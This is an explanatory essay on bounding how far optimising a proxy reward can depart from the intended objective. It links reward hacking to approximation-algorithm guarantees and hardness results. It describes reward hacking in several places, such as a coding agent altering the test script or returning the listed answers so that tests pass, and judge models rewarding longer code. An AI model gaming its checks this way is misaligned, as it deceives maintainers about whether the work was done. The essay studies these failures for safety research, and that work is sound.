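# Bounds on how far training signals and oversight can depart from the intended objective

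## Training signals, intended objectives and what a bound would say

Developers train an AI system by scoring its outputs and adjusting the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The scoring method must be able to run thousands of times a day, so developers use a test suite, a formula or a model fitted to human judgements. These usually can't measure everything the developers want, so researchers call the score a proxy. They call it reward hacking when a system scores well in ways that don't serve the developers' purpose. Most researchers study the problem empirically, by finding failures and patching them. In a smaller body of work, researchers try to prove that, under stated assumptions, there is a limit to how much can be lost on the intended objective by optimising the proxy. Computer scientists have comparable guarantees for some fast algorithms on hard problems, which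 are proven to achieve at least a fixed fraction of the best possible value.

The intended objective, R*, is what the designers want, treated as a number for each outcome, though nobody can compute it in full. The signal, R̂, is the computable stand-in. A policy is the system's rule for choosing outputs. For a language model, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) defines it as the probability of each response given a prompt. The reference policy is the system's policy before anyone optimised it against the signal, typically a model that has so far only learned to imitate good human answers.

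### A coding agent and its tests

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code. It can be trained by rewarding it when its changes pass a test suite. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes how such training tasks are built. An automated pipeline takes a finished change from a GitHub project, separates the repair from its tests, and restores the code to its state before the repair. The test script must fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. The agent receives the broken code and a written description of the problem, and its reward depends only on whether its changes pass the tests.

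The intended objective here is what the project's maintainers wanted. Part of it may be in offline discussions or in conventions that the description leaves out, and people often cannot state an expectation until they see a program violate it. Even a complete specification would not make it possible to check every program's correctness automatically, because by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide, for programs in general, whether they have a given non-trivial property of behaviour. The tests therefore check a finite number of cases. They can pass a wrong patch, which is a false positive, or fail a correct one, which is a false negative. *The Verification Horizon* has examples of tests that check functions unrelated to the task, and of tests whose expected output contains a typo that a correct program would not reproduce.

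An agent can also pass the tests without solving the problem. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, gives the agent a folder containing a problem statement, a solution file, a file of test cases and the script that runs them, all of which the agent can edit. It can submit a program that returns the listed answers, or change the script so that everything passes. The benchmark holds back 30% of the test cases (at most ten) without telling the agent. These hidden cases are a closer stand-in for R*, but nearly every measurement in this field still relies on a stand-in. The reported "error" of a signal is its distance from another signal that is harder to obtain and that the experimenters trust more.

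### How other signals go wrong

Some rewards are formulas that a designer writes by hand. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for the attic. Cleaning just the attic scores 1, while cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, even though the owner values the second result twice as much. The formula values the attic correctly but omits the other two rooms.

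Learned reward models replace the formula with a fitted one. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a model to score each response so that the difference between two scores predicts which response people prefer. The model learns to reward whatever features correlated with approval in the comparisons. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), these can include an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, and optimisation then drives the policy towards them.

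Reward models are trained on human ratings, which sometimes also serve directly as the training signal, and these ratings can be wrong. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of the research agenda of the Alignment Project at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes errors in the human labels from errors that a reward model makes when it generalises from them. A rater who has too little time, or who sees only part of the work, may approve an output that is subtly wrong. A reward model that reproduces those ratings perfectly will approve it too, even if it is trained on more data of the same kind.

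Oversight procedures are methods by which people or AI judges produce a signal, such as rating, critique and debate between AI systems. AI judges are cheaper than people, but they inherit the blind spots of the model that does the judging. The Qwen Team trained models to build web pages using an AI judge that looked at source code and screenshots. The models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their score. A judge that operated the page in a browser did not reward length this way.

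### Five outcomes and four kinds of error

The table below gives invented numbers for the coding agent example. Suppose the suite has twenty tests and the signal is the percentage that pass. One test contains a typing error, so an honest and complete repair scores 95. Tampering with the script is worth less than doing nothing, because the maintainers will believe the bug is gone.

| Outcome | Share of the reference policy's outputs | True value R* | Signal R̂ | R̂ − R* |
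|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete repair | 30% | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| Repair that misses a rare input | 40% | 80 | 85 | +5 |
| Partial repair | 20% | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| No useful change | 9% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Test script altered, bug still there | 1% | 0 | 100 | +100 |

The last column gives the error on a single outcome. Wang and colleagues call this difference, with the opposite sign, the proxy gap.

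If developers check the signal on outputs of the reference policy, the average absolute error is 5.5 points out of 100, and the altered script contributes only 1 of those points. The correlation between the two columns of values, weighted by the reference policy, also looks reassuring at 0.91. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy. The definition is meant to reflect how designers choose proxies. For example, they might use average vehicle speed to measure good traffic flow, which works for the way people normally drive. The definition allows the signal to be wrong by any amount on outputs that the reference policy hardly ever produces. The bottom row is such an output, and it has the highest signal value and the lowest true value in the table.

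*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found reward hacking in experiments even though the proxy and true reward had a clear positive correlation. A reward model's accuracy, the share of output pairs it ranks correctly, is no safer as a summary. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that for almost any two accuracy levels, there are two reward models with those accuracies such that training with the first improves the true reward much more slowly, even if the first is more accurate. Training is slow because the first model gives the initial policy's outputs nearly equal scores, which provide little signal for improving the policy.

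Another measure is the gap for the chosen policy, which is its average signal value minus its average true value. A policy that always picks the highest signal value in the table alters the script every time. Its average signal value is 100 and its average true value is 0, so the gap is 100.

Regret is the loss against the best available policy. Always delivering the complete repair would be worth 100, and the chosen policy is worth 0, so regret is 100. It equals the gap here only by coincidence. A signal that added 30 points to every output would have a gap of 30 but no regret, because the ranking would stay the same. A signal that rated the complete repair at 70 and everything else correctly would lead to the choice of the repair that misses a rare input, with a gap of zero and regret of 20. A useful guarantee therefore limits regret, since a limit on the gap only shows how far the score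 can be trusted.

If a policy maximises the signal, its regret is at most the amount by which the signal underestimates the best policy plus the amount by which it overestimates the chosen one. In the table, this bound is 5 + 100 = 105, and the actual regret is 100. The bound does not depend on the average over the data. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns choosing which measurements to take before making a prediction, covers a case in which the signal can only underestimate. The signal there equals the target minus a term for the uncertainty that more data would remove. Regret arises only when the best policy leads to states with more of this uncertainty than the chosen policy's states have, which happens when the best policy relies on states that are rare in the data. The underlying condition is called data coverage,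 which is how well the data behind a signal represent the outputs that an optimiser will reach.

### How far optimisation moves a policy

Few training methods move directly to the highest signal value. The simplest way to vary the amount of optimisation is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one the signal scores highest. If the policy is equally likely to produce a good output or a bad one, and the signal scores the good one higher, then best-of-2 returns the good output with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2.

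KL divergence measures how far a new policy has moved from the old one. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over outputs drawn from the new policy. It is 0 for identical policies and about 0.13 in the two-output example. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which earlier papers had treated as the exact value. For n = 2, this bound is about 0.19.

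Applied to the coding agent's five outcomes, best-of-n yields these averages:

| n | Signal value | True value | Gap | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3 | 73.8 | 2.5 | 26.2 |
| 6 | 94.2 | 92.0 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 95.7 | 85.1 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| 100 | 98.2 | 36.6 | 61.6 | 63.4 |

Up to n = 6, the imperfect signal raises the true value a great deal. After that, the true value falls while the signal value keeps rising, which is known as overoptimisation. This happens because a draw of 100 outputs has a 63% chance of containing at least one altered script, which the signal scores above everything else. Even a small departure from the reference policy is enough. A policy that always delivers the complete repair has a KL divergence of 1.2 from the reference policy, and one that always alters the script has a divergence of 4.6.

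In ordinary training, developers change the model itself rather than drawing outputs and selecting among them, and they commonly subtract from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence. Liu and colleagues describe this penalty as a way to stop the policy from drifting and exploiting weaknesses of the reward model. Most developers choose the multiple by trial and error. Without a theorem behind it, the penalty is a heuristic that usually works but has no proven limit on how badly it can fail.

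### What a bound can promise

An additive bound limits regret to ε points, so the policy's true value is at least the best value minus ε. A multiplicative bound guarantees a fraction of the best value, such as nine tenths. The difference matters on hard tasks, where even the best available policy may be worth only 10 points. An additive bound of 10 then allows a value of zero, while the nine-tenths bound guarantees at least 9.

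However, a bound stated as a fraction of the optimum needs a meaningful zero, and signals from human comparisons do not supply one. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding the same amount to every value leaves the data exactly as likely as before. If we add 100 to every true value in the table of outcomes, the altered script is worth 100 and the best value is 200, so the script now reaches half the optimum even though the agent has not changed. The shift does not affect additive bounds. To apply a multiplicative guarantee to AI training, one must first define what counts as zero value.

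Bounds also differ in what they cover. A worst-case bound holds for every task and every signal that meets the assumptions. An average-case bound holds only for the mean over some distribution of tasks, which can be low even when the agent fails completely on some of them. For example, an agent that loses all 100 points on one task in a hundred, and none on the others, has an average regret of one point. Worst-case bounds are stronger, but they require worst-case information. The bound on regret for best-of-n in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) grows with the reward model's largest error on any output. For the coding agent that error is 100 points rather than 5.5, and tests on ordinary outputs would probably miss it.

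### The question and four answers to it

The Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping advanced AI systems safe and under control, had £27 million available for about 60 projects in February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the part of its agenda closest to this subject, covers schemes in which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. It asks under what conditions such a scheme has desirable equilibria, meaning that the systems behave as intended when each plays its part as well as it can. It then asks "when are they provably impossible, and how can we bound their error?" The same three questions apply to a test suite or a reward model, and researchers have looked for answers in four areas.

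One view is that regret cannot be much larger than the signal's error if the signal stays close to the intended objective on every output an optimiser might reach.

The opposing view is that no fixed signal stays reliable under strong optimisation. It draws on a theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which applies when every probabilistic policy is available. The theorem shows that unless a signal is constant or ranks policies exactly as the intended objective does, some change of policy will raise the score and lower the true value.

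Others would limit the optimisation. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward for a policy penalised for departing from the reference policy.

The last group focuses on the oversight procedure and tries to prove that, under stated conditions, a judge of limited ability will reward the correct answer after listening to stronger AI systems argue.

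## What approximation algorithms guarantee for hard problems

Computer scientists began proving limits on how far an approximate algorithm's solution can fall short of the best one because many optimisation problems seem to have no fast exact algorithm. A fast algorithm here is one that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a fast algorithm can answer. NP contains those for which every yes answer has a proof that a fast algorithm can check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but nearly all computer scientists believe they do. If they are right, no fast algorithm solves an NP-hard problem exactly on every input.

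For a hard problem, one can accept either an exact algorithm that is slow on some inputs or solutions that are worse than optimal. Trevisan (2004), in *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, calls an algorithm for a minimisation problem r-approximate if, on every input, the value of its solution is at most r times the optimum. The number r is the approximation ratio, and a heuristic is an algorithm with no proven ratio. For a maximisation problem, the solution must be worth at least 1/r of the optimum. Many papers quote that fraction instead, so 8/7 and 7/8 can describe the same guarantee.

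### A cover at most twice the smallest

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that join some pairs of them. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. If the edges are streets and the vertices are junctions, putting cameras at the junctions in a cover gives every street a camera on at least one end. Finding the smallest cover is NP-hard.

The sensible-looking rule of repeatedly taking the vertex that touches the most uncovered edges guarantees no fixed ratio. One counterexample starts with 100 vertices on the left. For each number i from 2 to 100, as many non-overlapping groups of i left-hand vertices as will fit are formed, and each group gets a new right-hand vertex with an edge to every member. This produces 382 right-hand vertices. The 100 left-hand vertices are a cover, since every edge has a left end, but the rule never picks one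 of them. It first takes the right-hand vertex for i = 100, which touches 100 edges, while a left-hand vertex touches at most 99. The vertex for i = 99 then touches 99 edges and a left-hand vertex at most 98, and so on down. The rule returns all 382 right-hand vertices, and its ratio grows without limit on larger graphs of the same design.

A cruder algorithm does have a fixed ratio. It picks any edge with neither end in the cover, adds both ends, and repeats until no such edge remains. Håstad (2001), in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results*, credits the factor of 2 to an unpublished result by Gavril. The proof has three steps:

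1. The output is a cover, because the algorithm stops only when every edge has an end in it.
2. No two of the picked edges share a vertex. (Such a set of edges is called a matching.) If there are m of them, the output has 2m vertices.
3. Any cover at all, including the smallest, must contain an end of each picked edge, and these ends are all different. The smallest cover therefore has at least m vertices, and the output is at most twice as large.

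On the graph with 100 left-hand vertices, the algorithm returns at most 200 vertices, whichever edges it picks. The proof doesn't require knowing the size of the smallest cover, because the matching that the algorithm finds gives a lower bound on that size.

### Greedy selection and diminishing returns

Suppose a team can run only k of its test files on each change, and wants the k files that together execute the most lines of code. This is the maximum coverage problem, which is also NP-hard. The greedy algorithm first takes the file that executes the most lines, then repeatedly adds the file that executes the most lines not yet covered, until it has k files.

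Let OPT be the number of lines that the best k files execute together, and suppose greedy has covered c lines so far. The best k files between them execute at least OPT − c lines that greedy has missed, so at least one of those files would add (OPT − c)/k lines or more. Greedy takes the file that adds the most, so it gains at least that many. Each step therefore removes at least 1/k of the remaining shortfall, and after k steps

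shortfall ≤ (1 − 1/k)^k × OPT.

The factor is 1/4 for k = 2 and rises with k towards 1/e (about 0.37) without exceeding it, so greedy always covers at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63%.

A small example comes close to the limit for k = 2. Of 100 lines, file A executes the first 50, file B executes the last 50, and file C executes 26 of A's lines and 25 of B's. Greedy picks C first because it covers the most lines, 51, and then adds B, which covers 25 more, for a total of 76. Choosing A and B would have covered all 100.

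The argument works for many objectives besides coverage. A function that assigns a value to every set of items is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that an item adds at least as much to a small set as to any larger set that contains it. The function is monotone if adding items never lowers the value. Coverage functions, which add up the weights of everything the chosen sets cover, have both properties. *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I* (Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, 1978) extends the guarantee of 1 − 1/e to every monotone submodular function that gives the empty set a value of zero. The proof uses diminishing returns to show that one of the best k items must add at least its share of the shortfall. If items gained value in combination, the best k could be worth a great deal together while each of them added nothing alone.

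For example, a repair might need two edits that are worth 100 points together and nothing separately, while a cosmetic edit is worth 1 point. A greedy algorithm that picks two edits takes the cosmetic one first and finishes with 1 point out of a possible 100. The objective is known exactly and is easy to compute, but it lacks the structure that the proof needs.

More computation can guarantee a result closer to the optimum. *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1978) describes an algorithm that tries every possible starting group of q items and completes each group greedily. When selecting ten items, it guarantees 65% of the optimum with q = 0, which is the plain greedy algorithm, 69% with q = 1 and 73% with q = 2. Raising q by one multiplies the work by roughly the number of items available. The paper also proves that no algorithm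 with the same order of computation can guarantee more.

### Relaxations and certificates

The maximum cut problem is to divide a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Assigning each vertex by coin flip achieves at least half the optimum on average, because each edge has an even chance of running between the groups. For almost twenty years nobody improved on that constant. Earlier proofs compared the cut with the total number of edges, which can be nearly twice the largest cut, so proving a better ratio required a tighter upper bound. Goemans and Williamson (1995), in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming*, found such a bound and raised the guarantee to 0.878 of the optimum.

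They used a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every solution of the original and some others. Since the original's best solution is still allowed, the best value in the relaxation is at least as high as the true optimum.

In maximum cut, a number y_i, either +1 or −1, can record which group vertex i is in. Then (1 − y_i y_j)/2 is 1 when vertices i and j are in different groups and 0 when they are in the same one, so its sum over all edges is the size of the cut. Goemans and Williamson replaced each number with an arrow of length one that can point in any direction in a space of many dimensions, and each product y_i y_j with the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The numbers +1 and −1 correspond to two opposite arrows, so every ordinary cut is still a permitted solution. The new problem is a semidefinite program, which fast algorithms can solve to any desired accuracy.

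To turn the arrows back into two groups, the algorithm slices the space with a random plane through the origin and groups the vertices by which side their arrows lie on. The plane separates two arrows at angle θ with probability θ/π, and an edge between their vertices contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 to the relaxation's value. The probability is always at least 0.87856 times the contribution. The ratio is lowest at about 134 degrees, where the probability is 0.742 and the contribution is 0.844. Because this bound holds for every edge, the average cut is at least 0.878 times the relaxation's value, and therefore at least 0.878 times the largest cut.

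After the algorithm has run, the relaxation also provides a certificate that bounds the regret of the particular solution found. On one instance with 100 vertices and weighted edges, Goemans and Williamson took the best of 50 random planes and got a cut of weight 5,463,250. The relaxation's value was 5,463,946. The largest cut's weight must lie between the two, so even without knowing the optimum, one can tell that the regret is at most 696, or about 0.013%. In five of the ten instances in that set, the cut equalled the bound and was therefore optimal. The certificate is often far better than the general ratio. A person who distrusts the software can check it independently, because any permitted solution to a companion minimisation problem, called the dual, gives an upper bound on every cut.

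A certificate can understate how good a solution is but never overstate it. For example, the largest cut of a pentagon has 4 of its 5 edges, but the relaxation's value is about 4.52, so the certificate guarantees only that this cut is at least 88% of the optimum.

### Where the guarantees stop

Researchers can show that no fast algorithm achieves a given ratio by converting NP questions into problems with a gap between their possible optimal values. For example, if every yes-or-no question in NP could be quickly converted into a graph problem whose optimum is at least k when the answer is yes and below k/2 when it is no, then a fast algorithm that always reached at least half the optimum would reveal the answer to every such question. No such algorithm can exist if P ≠ NP.

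The older proofs of NP-hardness did not produce gaps of this kind for most problems. Many of them relied on 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables satisfies all of its clauses. Each clause lists three requirements of the form "this variable is true" or "this variable is false", and at least one must hold. Trevisan points out that in the formulas from the standard proof, it is always easy to satisfy all the clauses but one, whether or not the whole formula can be satisfied. Getting very near the optimum on these formulas therefore doesn't show whether they can be satisfied.

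In the early 1990s, Arora and colleagues proved the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem, which establishes a gap between how often a checker accepts proofs of true and false statements. The theorem says that every yes answer to a problem in NP has a proof that can be checked by reading a fixed number of bits at random places, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a correct proof of a true statement, and it rejects any purported proof of a false one at least half the time. Some schemes for debate between AI systems use this sort of spot check. The theorem itself does not depend on any unproven assumption.

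For each random choice, the checker tests a condition on a few bits, which can be written as a handful of clauses. Together, these clauses form a formula that some assignment fully satisfies if the statement is true, but if it is false, every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. So if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm for MAX-3SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible, can guarantee an approximation ratio above some constant less than 1.

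Håstad found the exact ratio for clauses with three different variables. A random assignment violates such a clause only if all three requirements fail, which has probability 1/8, so it satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm guarantees even slightly more, so random assignment, which ignores the formula, is as good as any fast algorithm in the worst case. *Approximating Satisfiable Satisfiability Problems* notes that the limit holds even for formulas in which all clauses can be satisfied at once.

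Håstad's result for linear equations is more relevant to people who work with imperfect signals, because it shows how much a small share of wrong equations can weaken a guarantee. Take equations in variables that are 0 or 1, where each equation fixes whether the sum of three variables is odd or even. If some assignment satisfies all of them, Gaussian elimination finds it quickly. If the best assignment satisfies only 99%, no fast algorithm can guarantee satisfying even 51%, assuming P ≠ NP. Random guessing satisfies half on average.

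For coverage, Feige (1998), in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover*, proved that no fast algorithm beats greedy's 1 − 1/e by any fixed amount unless P = NP. For set cover, the problem of covering all n points with the fewest sets, greedy uses at most about ln n times the minimum, and Feige showed that this is essentially the best possible. For this proof he assumed more than P ≠ NP, namely that some problem in NP cannot be solved in n^(c log log n) time for any constant c.

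For some problems, including maximum independent set and maximum clique, no constant ratio is possible if P ≠ NP. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges among them, and a clique is a set in which every pair has an edge. Swapping edges and non-edges turns one into the other, so the two problems are equally hard. The PCP checker defines a graph with a vertex for every way it can run and accept, and an edge between any two runs that disagree about some bit of the proof. An independent set is then a collection of runs that a single written proof could produce. The largest one has a run for every random choice if the statement being checked is true, and is at most half that size if the statement is false. If the checker runs twice and accepts only when both runs accept, the half becomes a quarter. Further repetitions bring it below any fixed fraction, which rules out every constant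 ratio.

Håstad showed that, if ZPP ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a clique within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the largest, for any positive ε, where n is the number of vertices. This is nearly the strongest result possible, because returning a single vertex is always within a factor of n. ZPP is the class of questions that a randomised algorithm can always answer correctly in polynomial time on average.

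The table lists the best guarantee for each problem and the limits that Håstad, Feige and Trevisan report. The limit for vertex cover comes from Ngo's lecture notes *Hardness of Approximation* (2006).

| Problem | Guarantee of a fast algorithm | Proven limit for fast algorithms | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX-3SAT, three different variables per clause | 7/8 of the optimum | nothing above 7/8 | P ≠ NP |
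| Maximum coverage | 1 − 1/e, about 63% | nothing above 1 − 1/e | P ≠ NP |
| Maximum cut | 0.878 | nothing above 16/17, about 0.941 | P ≠ NP |
| Vertex cover | 2 times the optimum | nothing below 1.3606 | P ≠ NP |
| Set cover | about ln n times the optimum | nothing below (1 − ε) ln n | NP needs more than n^(O(log log n)) time |
| Independent set, clique | little better than a factor of n | no factor of n^(1−ε) | ZPP ≠ NP |

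As the rows for maximum cut and vertex cover show, these results do not settle the best possible ratio for either problem. For maximum cut, Trevisan reports that 0.878 would be the best possible ratio if two further conjectures held. One is Khot's unique games conjecture, which posits that an especially strong kind of proof checker exists. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010), a set of tutorial notes, describes this conjecture as the basis for various optimal limits.

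All of these limits concern the worst input. In Goemans and Williamson's experiments, the cuts were usually within 4% of the relaxation's bound and never more than 9% from it. A problem with a poor ratio may be easy on the inputs that come up in practice, but the evidence for that is experience with similar inputs rather than a proof.

### When a guarantee does not carry over

Vertex cover has an approximation ratio of 2 and independent set has no constant ratio, even though an exact algorithm for one problem would solve the other. The vertices outside a cover have no edges between them, since the cover would have missed any such edge, so they form an independent set. Conversely, the vertices outside an independent set form a cover. The vertices outside the smallest cover are therefore the largest independent set.

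In a graph of 50 separate edges and 100 vertices, the matching algorithm picks every edge and returns all 100 vertices. The smallest vertex cover has 50 vertices, so the output is within the guaranteed factor of two. But the independent set left over is empty, although one of size 50 exists, so the same output achieves 0% of the optimum for independent set size.

Both objectives are known exactly here. If smaller covers count as better, the two rank every candidate identically and correlate perfectly. The additive loss also carries over, because the cover is 50 vertices too large and the independent set is 50 too small. The ratio does not carry over, because a cover of 100 vertices, twice the minimum, corresponds to an independent set of size zero.

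Even a much better approximation ratio for vertex cover would not guarantee a large independent set. In a graph made of ten separate cliques of 100 vertices each, an independent set can use at most one vertex from each clique, so the largest has 10 vertices and the smallest cover has the other 990. An algorithm that guaranteed covers within 1% of the minimum could still return a cover of 999 vertices, leaving an independent set of one vertex, a tenth of the maximum.

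Researchers use an approximation-preserving reduction to move a guarantee from one problem to another. Like any reduction, it translates each instance of the first problem into an instance of the second, and translates solutions back. It must also limit the loss for every suboptimal solution, whereas an ordinary reduction only has to preserve the optimum.

Trevisan describes a reduction from MAX-3SAT to independent set. Each clause becomes a triangle with a vertex for each of its three requirements. An edge also joins any two vertices in different triangles whose requirements contradict each other, such as "x is true" and "x is false". An independent set can use at most one vertex per triangle and never two contradictory ones, so t vertices give an assignment that satisfies at least t clauses. Conversely, an assignment that satisfies t clauses gives an independent set of t vertices. The size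 of the largest independent set therefore equals the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy, and an independent set 90% as large gives an assignment that satisfies at least 90% of that number. Because no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 7/8 of the optimum for MAX-3SAT unless P = NP, the same limit applies to independent set on these graphs.

The same graph gives a weaker result for vertex cover. With m clauses, the graph has 3m vertices, so the smallest cover has 2m vertices if all the clauses can be satisfied at once, and at least 17m/8 if at most 7/8 of them can. A drop of one eighth in the number of clauses that can be satisfied therefore guarantees an increase of only one sixteenth in the size of the smallest cover.

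### What the proofs need from the objective

In Trevisan's definition, an NP optimisation problem has a cost function that a fast algorithm can compute for any instance and any candidate solution. The approximation algorithms rely on this. Before each choice, the greedy algorithm compares how much every remaining item would add, and Goemans and Williamson could keep the best of 50 cuts because measuring a cut is easy. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) showed that, even for coverage functions, the guarantee of a constant approximation ratio is lost when the optimiser has only sampled values of the function.

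The proofs also need structure in the problem, and more structure allows stronger guarantees. In the travelling salesman problem, the objective is always to find the shortest tour through a set of cities, but the achievable ratio depends on the distances. If the distances can be arbitrary numbers, no fast algorithm can guarantee any ratio unless P = NP, because telling whether a tour of length zero exists is already NP-hard. If a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route, an algorithm that Christofides published in 1976 finds a tour at most 3/2 times the optimum. For cities on a flat map with straight-line distances, fast algorithms can achieve any chosen ratio above 1.

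No program can fully compute what a project's maintainers want from a patch, and nobody has shown that this objective has diminishing returns or any comparable property, so it meets neither condition. Developers can run the test suite on any candidate patch, and with enough structure they might prove a ratio for its score. To extend that ratio to the maintainers' objective, they would need an equivalent of the clause triangles, namely a proof that limits the loss on R* for every patch that scores well on R̂, including patches that don't reach the best score.

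## The case that an accurate signal carries a guarantee over

The most direct way to limit the loss on R* is to assume that the signal is nearly right on every output. However thoroughly an optimiser searches, it then loses at most twice the largest error on any output. Optimisation therefore cannot turn a small error into a large one, as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, suggests it will.

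### Small errors everywhere

Suppose the signal R̂ differs from R* by at most ε on every output. Let x be the output with the highest signal value and x* the output with the highest true value. Then

R*(x) ≥ R̂(x) − ε ≥ R̂(x*) − ε ≥ R*(x*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no output has a higher signal value than x. Regret is therefore at most 2ε. The same limit on the error holds for averages over outputs, so the proof also covers policies that choose at random. If the optimiser stops η points short of the highest signal value, regret is at most 2ε + η.

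The factor of 2 cannot be reduced. If two repairs are worth 80 and 70 points and the signal scores both at 75, the error is 5 points on each, and an optimiser that picks the worse one loses 10 points, twice the error.

The proof assumes no limit on the optimiser's ability or on how far the policy moves from the reference policy. In the coding agent example, the tests are wrong by at most 5 points on every outcome except the altered script. If the agent could not edit the script, any policy that reached the top score would lose at most 10 points. With the altered script included, ε is 100 and the bound is 200, which is useless because no policy can lose more than 100 points.

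### The ratio version

A similar argument carries over an approximation ratio. Suppose that true values are never negative, that R̂ always lies between (1 − δ) and (1 + δ) times R*, and that an algorithm finds an output x whose signal value is at least a fraction α of the highest one. Then

R*(x) ≥ R̂(x)/(1 + δ) ≥ α R̂(x*)/(1 + δ) ≥ α(1 − δ)/(1 + δ) × R*(x*).

*Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions* (Horel and Singer, 2024) states this result for signals that approximate a function with diminishing returns. Greedy selection has α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.632, on such functions. With a relative error of 10%, it is guaranteed 0.632 × 0.9/1.1, about 0.52, of the true optimum. An optimiser that maximised the signal exactly would be guaranteed 0.82.

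A bound on relative error is strict for worthless outputs. If an output's true value is 0, its signal value must also be 0, so no δ allows the altered script's score of 100.

The algorithm must also achieve the ratio α on the signal, which can be difficult even if the error is small. The guarantee for greedy selection depends on diminishing returns, and a signal within 10% of a function that has them may lack them. Horel and Singer proved that with n items to choose from and a relative error above roughly 1/√n (1% for 10,000 items), no algorithm that evaluates the signal a polynomial number of times can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum. Greedy selection of k items keeps most of its guarantee only if the error is well below 1/k.

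Their proof hides a random set H of valuable items, so that the value of a large selection depends mainly on how many of its items are in H. Nearly every large selection that an algorithm might try contains about the same share of H, so the signal can return a value that depends only on the selection's size and still be within the permitted error. The algorithm learns nothing about H from these values. A perfect optimiser would still find a good selection, since the inequality above holds with α = 1, but the error removes the structure that a fast algorithm needs.

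Averaging repeated evaluations can reduce error that comes from independent random draws. Horel and Singer show that when the values stay within a fixed range above zero, averaging on the order of n² log n draws for each selection is enough for the greedy algorithm to guarantee a constant approximation ratio.

### Accuracy at two policies

The earlier bound of 105 points for the coding agent used the signal's errors at only two policies. The post *Bounding Goodhart’s Law* gives a version that allows for imperfect optimisation, with three conditions on the best policy, π*, and the policy obtained by optimising the signal, π̂. With R*(π) and R̂(π) as a policy's average true value and average signal value, they are:

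1. R*(π*) − R̂(π*) ≤ ε, so the signal underestimates the best policy by at most ε.
2. R̂(π*) − R̂(π̂) ≤ ε, so the trained policy's signal value is at most ε below the best policy's.
3. R̂(π̂) − R*(π̂) ≤ ε, so the signal overestimates the trained policy by at most ε.

Adding the three inequalities cancels the signal values and gives R*(π*) − R*(π̂) ≤ 3ε. If π̂ maximises the signal, the second inequality contributes nothing to the bound, which is again 2ε.

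These conditions allow large errors in one direction. In the post's example, the true reward is 1 at the number 1 and 0 at every other number. If the signal instead gives a reward of 1 at 0.999, an agent that optimises it goes to 0.999 and gets no true reward. Another signal gives 0.999 at the number 1, 0.001 at 0.999 and −10 at 2. It is wrong by 10 at one point, but the agent still goes to the right number. Similarly, suppose a check for the coding agent gave a score of 0 to every output that touched the test script. It could also reject some honest partial repairs without doing harm, because the best policy doesn't produce them.

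The proof also works if π* is any other policy, and it then limits how much worse the trained policy can be than π*. The post suggests using a person's behaviour as π*. Developers would fit a signal that does not underestimate the value of the person's actions, train a policy on it, lower the signal on whatever the policy does, and repeat, adding more human examples as they go. The post offers this as an illustration and calls it a very flawed proposal.

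One commenter objected that the result assumes a correct model of the system and no adversarial pressure, and so covers only "regressional Goodhart", in which selecting for a high score also selects for the noise in it. The inequalities hold whatever the source of the error, but adversarial pressure makes the third condition harder to satisfy, because an optimiser selects for outputs that the signal overestimates.

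### Errors over many steps

An agent that takes many actions can accumulate an error at each step. Researchers usually multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. If the signal is wrong by at most ε at each step, its total for any policy is wrong by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

By the same argument as before, regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the largest possible total is 100, and an error of ε = 0.01 per step allows a regret of at most 2.

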